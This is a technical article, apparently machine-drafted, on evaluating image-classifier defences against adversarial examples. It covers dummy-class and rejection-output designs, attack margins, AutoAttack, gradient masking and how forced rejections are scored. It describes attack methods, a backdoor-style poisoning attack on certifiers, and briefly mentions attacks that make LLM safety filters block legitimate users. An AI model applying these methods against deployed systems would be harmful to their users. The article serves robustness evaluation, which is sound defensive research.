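# Dummy classes and rejection outputs as defences against adversarial examples

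## Classifiers, adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that an attacker has changed very slightly so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. Most defences change how the classifier learns but keep its list of possible answers. Others add an output that means "reject", or reject any input on which the model's confidence is low. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives every real class a dummy partner, and the system reports a prediction of the dummy as the real class. Papers on such designs often report better scores than ordinary classifiers get, but the improvement does not always come from the model. The evaluator may have counted every rejection as a successful defence, or the attack may have pushed images towards an output that does the defender no harm. To distinguish these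 cases from real robustness, a reader needs to know how the standard test works on an ordinary classifier.

### Logits, labels and budgets

A classification network ends in a list of numbers, one per class, which are its logits. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one. If z(i) is the logit of class i, then its softmax probability is

p(i) = exp z(i) / Σⱼ exp z(j).

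The predicted label is the argmax, the class with the highest value. Softmax keeps the logits in order, so the argmax is the same before and after it. Multiplying every logit by ten also leaves the labels unchanged, but it pushes the top probability towards one, which causes some attacks to fail.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, define an adversarial example for an image x with true label y as an image x′ that is close to x and that the classifier labels as something other than y. "Close" means within a perturbation budget ε under a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value, so an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker alter every pixel slightly. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, concede that no such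 distance matches human perception perfectly, and use these norms largely because earlier work did.

Defences are usually tested on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories, with 10,000 reserved for testing. The usual attack budget is 8/255 in ℓ∞, which lets the attacker shift each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The common ℓ2 budget is 0.5, with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Shifting all 3,072 colour values by the full ℓ∞ budget would make a change of ℓ2 length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Scores under the two budgets are therefore not comparable, and those under ℓ2 tend to be higher.

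Measured robustness also depends on the attacker's access. A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defence. A black-box attacker can only query the model, or build attacks on a substitute and hope that they transfer. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, measured the difference on one CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy was 50.0% under a seven-step white-box attack, and 64.2% on images made by running the same attack on an independently trained copy. On images made with an undefended copy, the network's accuracy was 86.0%, barely below its accuracy on clean images.

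A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. Every successful targeted attack therefore also counts as a successful untargeted one, so a model that withstands all untargeted attacks withstands all targeted ones too. This is why papers that propose defences normally report results for untargeted attacks.

### How an attacker searches

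The attacker picks a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, and looks for the point within the budget where it is highest. The standard tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, climbs. In the ℓ∞ version:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the colour values, holding the network's weights fixed.
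3. Move each colour value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Clip any value that has moved more than ε from the original, or has left the valid range.
5. Return to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

In symbols, each step is xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign ∇L(xₜ, y)), where Π is the clipping. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2 within a budget of 8, with 20 rounds in their hardest test. A single large step reduced their defended network's accuracy to 56.1%, and 20 rounds of PGD reduced it to 45.8%. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better.

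The conjecture depends on the loss being a good guide, and the usual choice sometimes isn't. Cross-entropy is −log p(y), the negative logarithm of the probability on the true class. Its gradient is

(p(y) − 1) ∇z(y) + Σ p(i) ∇z(i), summed over the wrong classes i.

When the network is very confident, p(y) is close to one and every other p(i) is close to zero. All the weights in this expression are then very small, and the computer may round the gradient to exactly zero. This leaves PGD with no direction to follow, even if an adversarial example lies well within the budget.

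The Carlini-Wagner margin objective avoids softmax and works on the logits:

max over i ≠ y of z(i), minus z(y).

The margin objective is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the right class. It is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong, which is what counts as a successful attack on an ordinary classifier, but not on one with extra outputs. Carlini and Wagner's attacks looked for the smallest successful perturbation by trading off this objective against the perturbation's size. When the perturbation budget is fixed, evaluators usually run PGD on the margin instead.

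In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which needs no tuning. Two of the four are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. They start with a step of 2ε and check progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, they halve the step and resume from the best point so far.

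The first version, APGD-CE, maximises the cross-entropy. The second, APGD-DLR, maximises the "difference of logits ratio", which is the margin divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so rescaling the logits doesn't change it. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant that replaces the strongest wrong class with a chosen one and slightly adjusts the divisor, and runs it against nine wrong classes. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label, also with nine targets. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box attack that tries random changes, with up to 5,000 queries per image, and keeps those that help. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

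Three of the CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested show why one attack is not enough to measure robustness. The figures are percentages of test images still classified correctly.

| Model | Clean | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR (targeted) | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | First reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
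| Network with a substitute for softmax cross-entropy | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Network with a "k-winners-take-all" activation (ε = 0.031) | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

On the first model, the three gradient attacks agree to within half a percentage point. On the second, running only APGD-CE would have indicated nearly 90% robustness, although the model has none. AutoAttack gave a lower robustness figure than the original paper for 48 of 49 deterministic models, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them.

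### Adversarial training and its price

The most dependable defence is to train on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues write adversarial training as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, δ for a perturbation within the budget, and E for the average over the training data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the perturbation with the highest loss, which PGD approximates anew for each batch of images. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the network trains on the perturbed images with their original labels. The inner search has to find strong perturbations. When the team instead trained at the full budget with single-step attacks, the network overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations those attacks produce and had no resistance to PGD.

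Training this way lowers accuracy on clean images. The wide CIFAR-10 network in the same experiments reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The loss persists in later models. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared published CIFAR-10 models trained at 8/255 with undefended models of the same or a closely related architecture, and found that the defended models were 7.59 percentage points less accurate on average. Wang and colleagues attribute this loss to the requirement that a clean image and its attacked version share one class, and propose dummy classes to relax it.

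### What a robustness score can show

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that keep the correct label under every attack tried within the budget. Images that the model misclassifies without any attack also lower robust accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack meets its success criterion, so it depends on which inputs are included. For the network with 87.3% clean and 45.8% robust accuracy, the rate is 47.5% among images it had classified correctly before the attack, or 54.2% if every test image that ends up with a wrong label counts as a success. Both figures are legitimate, but a paper has to state which it uses.

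Either way, the evaluator has tried only some of the possible perturbations. Carlini and Wagner distinguish two ways to assess a network's robustness: proving a lower bound, and constructing attacks, which give an upper bound. A measured robust accuracy is an upper bound because the images that were broken are certainly breakable, and stronger attacks might break some of those that survived. The k-winners-take-all network in the table is an example. Its designers reported 52.4%, AutoAttack lowered the figure for the same model to 18.50%, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard for such models, now lists it at 7.40%, after 30 restarts of Square Attack and one of APGD-CE.

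That network keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so its output changes abruptly when the input changes slightly, and the gradient is of little use to an attacker. This is called gradient masking. Adversarial examples still exist, but following the gradient doesn't lead to them. An early case was defensive distillation, in which a second network learns from the softened outputs of a first. It cut the success rate of the attacks then known from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that these attacks failed because distillation had made the inputs to softmax much larger. They shrank those inputs again, made two other small changes to a standard attack, and got the network to assign the label they chose to 96.4% of images of handwritten digits.

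Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on gradients that the design itself had spoiled. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Some of the designs included a step with no usable derivative. Against these the attacker runs the real computation forwards and puts a smooth approximation in its place when computing the gradient. Others added randomness, which the attacker averages out over many draws. The paper also lists symptoms that an evaluator can check for without knowing the cause:

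- a one-step attack beats an iterative one
- a black-box attack beats a white-box one
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss
- a much larger budget does not raise the success rate
- an unlimited budget does not bring accuracy to zero

The k-winners-take-all row of the table has the second symptom in plain view, with Square Attack well ahead of every gradient attack.

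The general remedy is an adaptive attack, which the evaluator designs with full knowledge of the defence, including the deployed rule that turns logits into the answer a user sees. Evaluators can attempt this and still overestimate robustness. Tramèr and colleagues tested thirteen published defences, almost all of which had already faced attacks that their own designers called adaptive. Using existing techniques, they substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Often the original evaluators had reused an attack built for an earlier defence. In other cases they had chosen a loss that was a poor proxy for success, so even the image that maximised it could be one the model still handled correctly. This second fault is a particular danger when evaluating models with extra outputs. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, and Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack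 only as a minimum test for new defences.

### The current level on CIFAR-10

An ordinary network on RobustBench has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy at 8/255. The leading entry, a very large adversarially trained network from 2024, has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. It was trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to the usual data. The network of Mądry and colleagues has 44.04% robust accuracy, the best model of 2019 has 59.53%, and the best of 2023 has 71.07%.

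The second-ranked model on the leaderboard is a modified version of the first. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack alone, and Bunzel, who ranks by that figure, calls it the most robust model. The leaderboard ranks it second because an attack adapted to the modification lowers its score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the unmodified network.

Two 2026 papers report higher robust accuracy, but each uses a different test, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the leaderboard's. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) replaces the last layer of the leading network with one that compares distances. This raises robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% under an attack protocol written for that design, and lowers clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), a randomised network reaches 76.63% without adversarial training, under the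 version of AutoAttack for random models. That version omits FAB, which Croce and Hein found unsuitable for such models.

Small networks have lower robust accuracy. Wang, Liu and colleagues ran their first experiments on an 18-layer network. The best 18-layer entry on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 58.50%, and it was trained with 100 million synthetic images.

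## How the prediction rule decides what an attack must achieve

An untargeted attack on an ordinary classifier succeeds when any wrong class has the highest logit. That criterion can mislead on a network with extra outputs, because the highest logit may belong to a rejection output, in which case the user gets no class, or to a dummy class that the system converts to the correct class. The criterion for success therefore depends on the deployed prediction rule.

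Four deployed rules cover most designs. Two of them let the system reject inputs, so an attacker can also attempt forced rejection, which means making the system reject an input it would otherwise have classified correctly. The table gives the conditions for a successful attack, where y is the true class, t is the attacker's chosen wrong class, ⊥ is the rejection output, and all logits are those of the attacked image.

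| Deployed rule | Untargeted attack succeeds if | Targeted attack succeeds if | Forced rejection succeeds if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain argmax over K classes | a wrong class has the highest logit | z(t) is the highest logit | impossible |
| K classes plus ⊥ | a wrong class has the highest of the K + 1 logits | z(t) is the highest of the K + 1 logits | z(⊥) is the highest logit |
| K classes and a separate rejection test | a wrong class has the highest logit and the input passes the test | z(t) is the highest logit and the input passes the test | the input fails the test |
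| K classes and K paired dummy classes | a wrong class or its dummy has the highest of the 2K logits | z(t) or z(t + K) is the highest of the 2K logits | impossible |

### Plain argmax and the rejection output

The plain rule reports the class with the highest logit:

ŷ = argmax over i = 1, …, K of z(i).

Its margin is

z(y) − max over i ≠ y of z(i).

This is the Carlini-Wagner objective with its sign reversed, so an untargeted attack succeeds when it turns negative.

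A network with a rejection output has K + 1 logits. The system again takes the highest, and gives no class if that is z(⊥). Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, state the condition for safety one wrong class at a time: at every point within the budget, either z(y) or z(⊥) must be at least as high as that class's logit. Taking all the wrong classes together gives the margin

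max(z(y), z(⊥)) − max over wrong classes k of z(k).

The attacker now has to raise the logit of a wrong class above both z(y) and z(⊥). Lowering z(y) is not enough if z(⊥) then becomes the largest logit. To force a rejection, the attacker has to raise z(⊥) above all K class logits, and in practice can do this with a targeted attack with ⊥ as the target.

Some networks have several rejection outputs. Baharlouei and colleagues point out that adding a layer that takes the maximum of these outputs would merge them into one. The margin therefore keeps its form, with z(⊥) standing for the highest rejection output.

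### A separate rejection test

Other systems leave the K-class network as it is and add a test. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) writes the rule with a certainty score M(x) and a threshold τ (the paper's own symbol is t):

answer = argmax z(i) if M(x) ≥ τ, and ⊥ if M(x) < τ.

A common choice for M(x) is the highest softmax probability. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to C.-K. Chow's work in 1957. Chow's rule rejects an input when the probability of its most likely class is below a threshold, and it is optimal if the probabilities are true. An attacker can change a network's softmax values without changing what the image shows, so the optimality result doesn't apply to attacked images.

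To get a wrong answer out of such a system, the attacker must meet two conditions together. The margin is the larger of two numbers,

z(y) − max over i ≠ y of z(i), and τ − M(x′),

and the attack succeeds when both are negative. If M is the highest softmax probability and τ is above one half, the conditions reduce to one. Only one class can hold more than half the probability, so the attack succeeds exactly when some wrong class reaches τ.

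Suppose there are three classes, the true class is 1, and the system rejects an image when its highest class probability is below 0.7. With logits (2, 2.5, 0), class 2 has the highest probability, 0.59, so the system rejects the image. With logits (2, 4, 0), class 2 has a probability of 0.87, so the system gives the wrong answer. An attack that stops as soon as the most probable class changes may stop at the rejected image and never reach the one that the system misclassifies.

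An attack can force a rejection without changing which class has the highest logit. With logits (2, 1, 0), class 1 ranks first, but its probability is only 0.67, so the system rejects the input. Multiplying the logits by ten raises that probability above 0.9999, and the system accepts.

A rejection test can use disagreement between classifiers instead of confidence. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) describes a defence called Buffer Zones, in which several classifiers vote and the system rejects any input on which they disagree. An attacker who wants a wrong answer must get the same wrong label from every classifier, while one who only wants a rejection needs to change a single vote.

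A separate test may look like a different problem from a rejection output, but an attacker can convert one into the other. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, did so for a detector whose own logit d is positive when it flags an input as adversarial. They built a combined function with K + 1 outputs:

G(i) = z(i) for i ≤ K, and G(K + 1) = (d + 1) · max over j of z(j).

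If the largest class logit is positive, the last output is the highest exactly when d is positive. Any attack that gets G to pick a wrong class therefore both fools the classifier and passes the detector. Carlini and Wagner ran their standard attack on G instead of the network, and the attack succeeded every time against a detector of adversarial handwritten digits. The exact form of G matters less than that it gives the same answer as the deployed system and keeps its values on a scale that gradient descent can work with.

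### Paired dummy classes

In the design that Wang and colleagues introduced, the network has 2K outputs, and output y + K is the dummy of class y. The system finds the highest of all 2K logits, at position g, and reports

ŷ = g if g ≤ K, and ŷ = g − K if g > K.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, give the matching margin:

max(z(y), z(y + K)) − max over all other outputs i of z(i).

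The "other outputs" include the dummies of the wrong classes. The attacker can succeed through any of these dummies, because the system reports each one as the class it belongs to.

### The same logits under different rules

Let K = 3 and the true class be 1. In the paired rows of the table below, a semicolon separates the three real classes from their dummies, which are in the same order. Output 4 is therefore the dummy of class 1, and output 5 is the dummy of class 2.

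| Logits | Deployed rule | Highest output | Answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | plain | 1 | 1, correct | 1 |
| (2, 1, 0) with z(⊥) = 5 | rejection output | ⊥ | none, rejected | 4 |
| (2, 1, 0; 5, 0, 0) | plain, over all six outputs | 4 | 4, an error | −3 |
| (2, 1, 0; 5, 0, 0) | paired | 4 | 1, correct | 4 |
| (2, 4, 0; 3, 0, 0) | paired | 2 | 2, wrong | −1 |
| (2, 1, 0; 3, 4, 0) | paired | 5 | 2, wrong | −1 |

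With the logits (2, 1, 0; 5, 0, 0), an evaluator who treats the six outputs as ordinary classes counts the attack as successful by a wide margin, even though the user gets the correct answer, also by a wide margin.

The second row has the same numbers for the real classes and the same 5 on an extra output, but the user gets no answer. The margin of 4 means that the attacker is far from producing a wrong label, not that the system worked. An attacker who wanted to force a rejection has already succeeded.

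In the last two rows, the user gets the wrong answer, 2, for different reasons. In (2, 4, 0; 3, 0, 0), the real output for class 2 is the highest. In (2, 1, 0; 3, 4, 0), the real output for class 2 is only 1, lower than the real output for class 1, but the attack succeeds because class 2's dummy output, 4, is the highest. An attack that checked only the three real outputs would miss this success.

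### A new outcome or a misdirected attack

A rejection output adds a third outcome to "right" and "wrong", so evaluators must decide whether a rejection counts as harm. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, argue that rejection does little harm in many applications. A diagnostic model that detects a possible attack can trigger further tests, and a self-driving car that cannot identify an object with confidence can avoid it, stop, or hand control to a person. They therefore count an attack as successful only if the model outputs a wrong label instead of rejecting the input. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) defines robust error in the same way, as do Mahmood and colleagues for defences that can return a "null" label.

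*When Not to Classify* (2017) adds that a rejection may reveal the least information to someone trying to reverse-engineer the model. Its example of a well-designed system is a biometric lock that denies access whenever there is significant doubt. But an attacker who gets a legitimate user locked out has harmed that user, even though the system never mistook one person for another.

Any system that can reject therefore has two scores under attack, both for the same network. One is the usual robust accuracy. The other, robust accuracy with rejection, counts an image if the model labels it correctly when clean and either labels it correctly or rejects it at every attacked point. The scores differ by the images that the model labels correctly when clean and on which the attacker can force a rejection but not a wrong label.

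A paired design adds no outcome. Every input still gets one of the K real classes, and the answer is either right or wrong. To see this in the formulas, give each class the higher of its two logits:

w(k) = max(z(k), z(k + K)).

The highest of the 2K logits belongs to class k or its dummy exactly when w(k) is the highest of the K merged values. The paired rule is therefore the plain rule applied to w, and its margin is the plain margin, w(y) − max over k ≠ y of w(k). In the example, (2, 4, 0; 3, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 0; 3, 4, 0) both merge to (3, 4, 0), which is an ordinary three-class misclassification. The success criterion is the same from the user's point of view, but the attacker must optimise a different function of the 2K logits.

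An attack that optimises the wrong function can appear to make a lot of progress without changing the prediction. Suppose the clean image has logits (5, 1, 0; 2, 0, 0). Across all six outputs, the strongest competitor of output 1 is its own dummy, so the plain margin is 5 − 2 = 3. The attack therefore follows the gradient of z(1) − z(4), which doesn't involve the logits of class 2 or its dummy. It lowers z(1) and raises z(4) until the logits are (2, 1, 0; 5, 0, 0) and the plain margin is −3. The merged logits are (5, 1, 0) both before and after the attack, so the paired margin is still 4.

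The effect on the reported score depends on how the evaluator checks the final image. Scoring the raw outputs counts the attack as a success, which makes the defence look weaker than it is. If the evaluator attacks the raw outputs but applies the mapping before scoring, the answer counts as correct. The defence then looks stronger than it is, because the attack was not designed to find an answer that is wrong after mapping. Yu and colleagues attribute the high scores of such defences under standard attacks to this mismatch. An attack they designed for the paired rule lowered one network's robust accuracy from 58.61% to 29.52%.

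Wang and colleagues assume that their white-box attacker does not know the mapping, because it lies outside the network's own computation and a designer could put the dummies in any order. They accept that an attacker could work out the pairs by querying the system. Hiding the mapping seems to add little protection. CIFAR-10 has only ten pairs, and training steers attacked images of each class towards that class's dummy, so an attacker with the weights could probably recover most of the pairs by attacking a few images of each class and noting which dummy scores highest. In any case, an adaptive attacker is assumed to know the whole deployed rule, including the mapping.

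The margins for a rejection output and for a paired dummy look almost identical, since in both the attacker has to beat the higher of two logits. The difference is that ⊥ is a safe output for images of every class, while the dummy of class 1 is safe only for images of class 1. An image of any other class assigned to that dummy is misclassified.

A rejection output can also misdirect an attack. An attack that pushes z(y) below the largest of the other K outputs may do so by raising z(⊥), which counts as a failure if rejections are scored as safe. Mahmood and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained substitute networks to imitate defences that can reject, because an untargeted attack on a substitute that had learned the null label could end at that label. To avoid modifying the attack, they left out all training images that the defence had rejected. They left open whether including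 those images and modifying the attack would work better. A high score for a design that can reject may therefore result from the scoring, the attack, or both. Paired designs don't require a choice about how to score rejections.

Even a loss that includes the extra output can be higher for a harmless image than for a successful attack. Laidlaw and Feizi tried −log(p(y) + p(⊥)) as a training loss, which is low when either safe output is likely. If the true class has a probability of 0.3, ⊥ has 0.3 and one wrong class has 0.4, the answer is wrong and the loss is 0.51. If the true class has 0.3, ⊥ has none and seven wrong classes have 0.1 each, the answer is right and the loss is 1.20. An attacker maximising this loss would prefer the second image, which is harmless. The margin doesn't have this fault, because its sign agrees with the deployed rule at every point. Replacing ⊥ with the dummy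 of the true class gives the same numbers for a paired design.

### Models that reject every altered input

If rejections under attack don't count as errors, a model that rejects everything has an adversarial error of 0%, as Laidlaw and Feizi note. They rule this model out by also measuring natural error, the share of unaltered inputs that a model misclassifies or rejects, which is 100% in this case, and minimising a weighted sum of the two errors. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* also warns that a classifier could avoid wrong labels under attack by answering "don't know" to natural images as well. *Learning to Verify* (2026) describes judging models that can reject inputs on both the quality of their predictions and the share of inputs they answer.

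Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, builds the safeguard into a single definition. A model is robust on an image x with label y if

f(x) = y, and f(x′) is y or ⊥ for every x′ within the budget.

The condition on the clean image excludes a model that rejects everything, but not one that labels every clean image correctly and rejects every altered copy, however slight the alteration. That model meets both conditions on every image, so its robust accuracy with rejection is 100%. But an attacker can force it to reject any image by changing one colour value by 1/255, so its ordinary robust accuracy is 0%.

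A model with imperfect clean accuracy would benefit just as much. Suppose the undefended network on RobustBench had a detector that rejected every altered image and accepted every clean one. Its robust accuracy with rejection would equal its clean accuracy of 94.78%, about 21 percentage points above the leaderboard's best robust accuracy, yet it would label no attacked image correctly. Such a detector would be very valuable in a system that can send doubtful cases to a person, but in one that has to keep working while under attack, it would let an attacker stop the system by altering its inputs.

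The opposite problem arises when a detector rejects attacked images that the classifier would have got right. According to *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 classify more than half of adversarial inputs correctly, so it makes more sense to reject inputs the network is likely to misclassify than inputs that someone has altered. A score that doesn't penalise rejections can't distinguish these two policies, because it gives a correct label and a rejection the same credit.

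This shortcut doesn't work with paired dummies. If a network's highest logit is always the dummy of class 1, the network predicts class 1 for every image, which is correct for one in ten CIFAR-10 test images.

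## What a rejection costs and how it is scored

A system that can reject inputs can get very different scores from the same attack results, depending on how the scoring penalizes rejections. Most papers on such systems don't penalize rejecting an attacked image, but a few do.

### Robust risk with rejection

Tramèr turns the safety condition for a single image into an average over the test distribution:

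R(f) = E [ max over x′ within ε of 1{ f(x) ≠ y or f(x′) ∉ {y, ⊥} } ].

The indicator 1{…} is 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. R(f) is the robust risk with rejection, and robust accuracy with rejection is 1 − R(f). An image is safe if it adds nothing to this risk.

The clean image lies within the perturbation budget, so a model that mislabels it already fails the condition on perturbed versions. The separate clean condition adds only that rejecting the clean image also counts as a failure. This prevents a model from scoring well by rejecting everything, and it means that robust accuracy with rejection can never exceed clean accuracy.

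Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 clean test images correctly. Under attack, 400 of the 900 keep their label at every point within the budget, 350 can be driven to rejection but not to a wrong label, and the other 150 can be driven to a wrong label. The score is 75% if rejections under attack don't count as errors, since 750 images are then safe, and 40% if they do. An attacker succeeds on 150 of the 900 images (17%) if the goal is a wrong label, and on at least 350 (39%) if the goal is a rejection.

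*ATRO* (Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020) takes a middle course by giving every rejection a fixed cost c between 0 and ½, where a wrong label costs 1. It considers two classes, so at c = ½ random guessing would do as well on average as rejecting. At c = 0.2, the 350 forced rejections in the example cost as much as 70 wrong labels, and the average loss is 0.32.

### What other scores leave out

Many papers on detectors report two error rates instead. The false-positive rate is the share of clean images that the detector rejects, and the false-negative rate is the share of attacked images that it accepts. Neither takes account of the classifier's label. An attacked image that the system accepts and labels correctly still counts as a false negative, while a clean image that it accepts and mislabels doesn't count at all. Tramèr combines the two rates with the clean error in a bound:

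R(f) ≤ false-positive rate + false-negative rate + clean error.

For one published CIFAR-10 detector, the three terms were 20%, 19% and 5%, so its robust accuracy with rejection is at least 56%. This bound is pessimistic because one image can count toward more than one term. However, its reliability depends on the attack used to measure the false-negative rate, and many papers measured that rate on a fixed set of attacked images.

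Both rates depend on the detector's threshold. The ROC curve plots the share of attacked images rejected against the share of clean images rejected at every threshold. The area under it (AUC) is the probability that the detector scores a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Suppose detector A scores 5% of clean images as more suspicious than every attacked image, and the other 95% as less suspicious. Detector B scores 95% of attacked images as more suspicious than every clean image, and the other 5% as less suspicious. Both have an AUC of 0.95. If the operator can reject at most 4% of clean images, A catches no attacked images and B catches 95% of them. Tramèr could not derive a useful bound on the robust risk from an AUC alone.

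Another approach is to set the rejection threshold so that the system accepts a fixed share of clean inputs, and to report the error at that threshold. This makes methods comparable, but the overall rejection rate depends on which clean inputs are used to measure the share. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, set thresholds on CIFAR-10 so that each method rejected 5% of the clean validation images it had classified correctly. An adversarially trained network with a confidence threshold then rejected 13% of all clean test images, because it also rejected many that it would have misclassified.

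The same network shows why accuracy on accepted inputs is an inadequate measure on its own. The threshold raised this accuracy on clean images to 90.6%, from 84.8% without rejection. But the network accepted only 87% of clean images, so the share of all clean images it labelled correctly fell to about 79%. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes the usual practice for classifiers that can reject as reporting accuracy on accepted inputs together with coverage, the share of inputs accepted.

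*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) measured coverage and accuracy under attack for several kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, rejecting the images with the most uncertain predictions. Networks with higher robust accuracy were not reliably better at rejecting their own errors. For three strong existing methods, keeping errors to at most 5% of accepted answers meant accepting only 18% to 26% of attacked images. These figures are probably too high, because the main attack, AutoAttack, searches for a wrong label but does not try to lower the network's uncertainty.

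### Forced rejection as an attack on availability

Computer security distinguishes attacks on integrity from attacks on availability. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) describes an integrity violation as giving the attacker access to something the classifier protects, and an availability violation as denying access to legitimate users. A wrong label is typically an integrity failure, while a forced rejection is an availability failure. A score that doesn't penalize rejections ignores these availability failures.

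Such attacks need not change any label. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) describes an "underconfidence attack", which raises a model's uncertainty until operators or other software ignore its output. The attack in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) severely damages uncertainty estimates, even with small perturbations, without changing any predicted label. Language models with safety filters that can block requests have the same weakness. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) reports attacks that trigger false alarms in the filter so that it blocks legitimate users.

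What a forced rejection costs depends on what happens next. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, divide fallbacks into two kinds. Some keep the system answering with a cruder method. If a is the share of inputs rejected, average usefulness is then

(1 − a) · u(model) + a · u(fallback),

which falls steadily as a rises. Others stop the system or call on something more expensive, often a person, and the average cost per input is

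c(model) + a · c(fallback).

According to Lorenz and colleagues, a person takes roughly a thousand times as long as a model to classify an input. If the model takes 1 unit of time per input and a person takes 1,000, rejecting 1% of inputs for human review raises the average to 11 units. An attacker who forces the rejection rate up to 90% raises the average to 901 units, and few organisations keep enough reviewers in reserve to handle that.

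One of their examples is an app store that scans submissions for malware and sends doubtful ones to human reviewers. An attacker gains little by getting their own app sent to review. But if the attacker hides the trigger in a software library that many developers use, those developers' apps go to review too, and the queue delays everyone's updates. In another example, a sticker on a traffic sign makes every passing self-driving car hand control to its driver. Forced rejection therefore does little harm when it mainly affects the attacker's own inputs and the fallback has spare capacity, but it is dangerous when it affects other people's inputs or when nobody is ready to take over.

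Lorenz and colleagues built an attack that works through the training data. Their system rejects an input unless a program called a certifier can prove that no small perturbation would change its label. They added 1% more training images, each with a white square in one corner and a random label. For an adversarially trained network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this poisoning cut the certifier's success rate on images with the square from 92.3% to 15.7% at a perturbation budget of 0.02 (on a scale of 0 to 1). On ordinary images the rate fell only from 92.1% to 91.5%, so a routine test would not have revealed the problem.

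### A charge that depends on the size of the change

Chen and colleagues object to scoring rejections without a penalty because this raises the scores of models that reject images they could have classified. Their main example is CCAT, a training method that lowers a network's confidence on perturbed images so that a confidence threshold will reject them. On MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.4, CCAT rejected only 1.8% of clean images and had a robust accuracy with rejection of 75.5%. But for 99.3% of the test images, it also rejected at least one copy perturbed by no more than 0.02. This is close to the behaviour of a model that accepts clean images and rejects every altered copy.

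Their remedy is a rejection loss ℓ(r), where r is the size of the perturbation. It lies between 0 and 1 and never increases with r. Rejecting a barely altered image is expensive because the model should be able to label it. Rejecting a heavily altered one is cheaper because a correct label may be out of reach. They use two forms:

- the step loss, which is 1 if r ≤ α₀ε and 0 otherwise
- the ramp loss, (1 − r/ε)ᵗ, which falls from 1 at the clean image to 0 at the edge of the budget

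For each image, the attacker chooses the outcome with the higher loss, either a wrong label, with a loss of 1, or a rejection, with a loss of ℓ(r). The total robust loss is the average of these losses over all images. Because ℓ(r) is highest for small perturbations, an attacker who can only force a rejection will use the smallest perturbation that does so.

In the example of 1,000 images, the total robust loss depends on how far the attacker must move the 350 images to get them rejected. The table compares two cases, one where the attacker must move each of them by half the budget and one where a tenth is enough.

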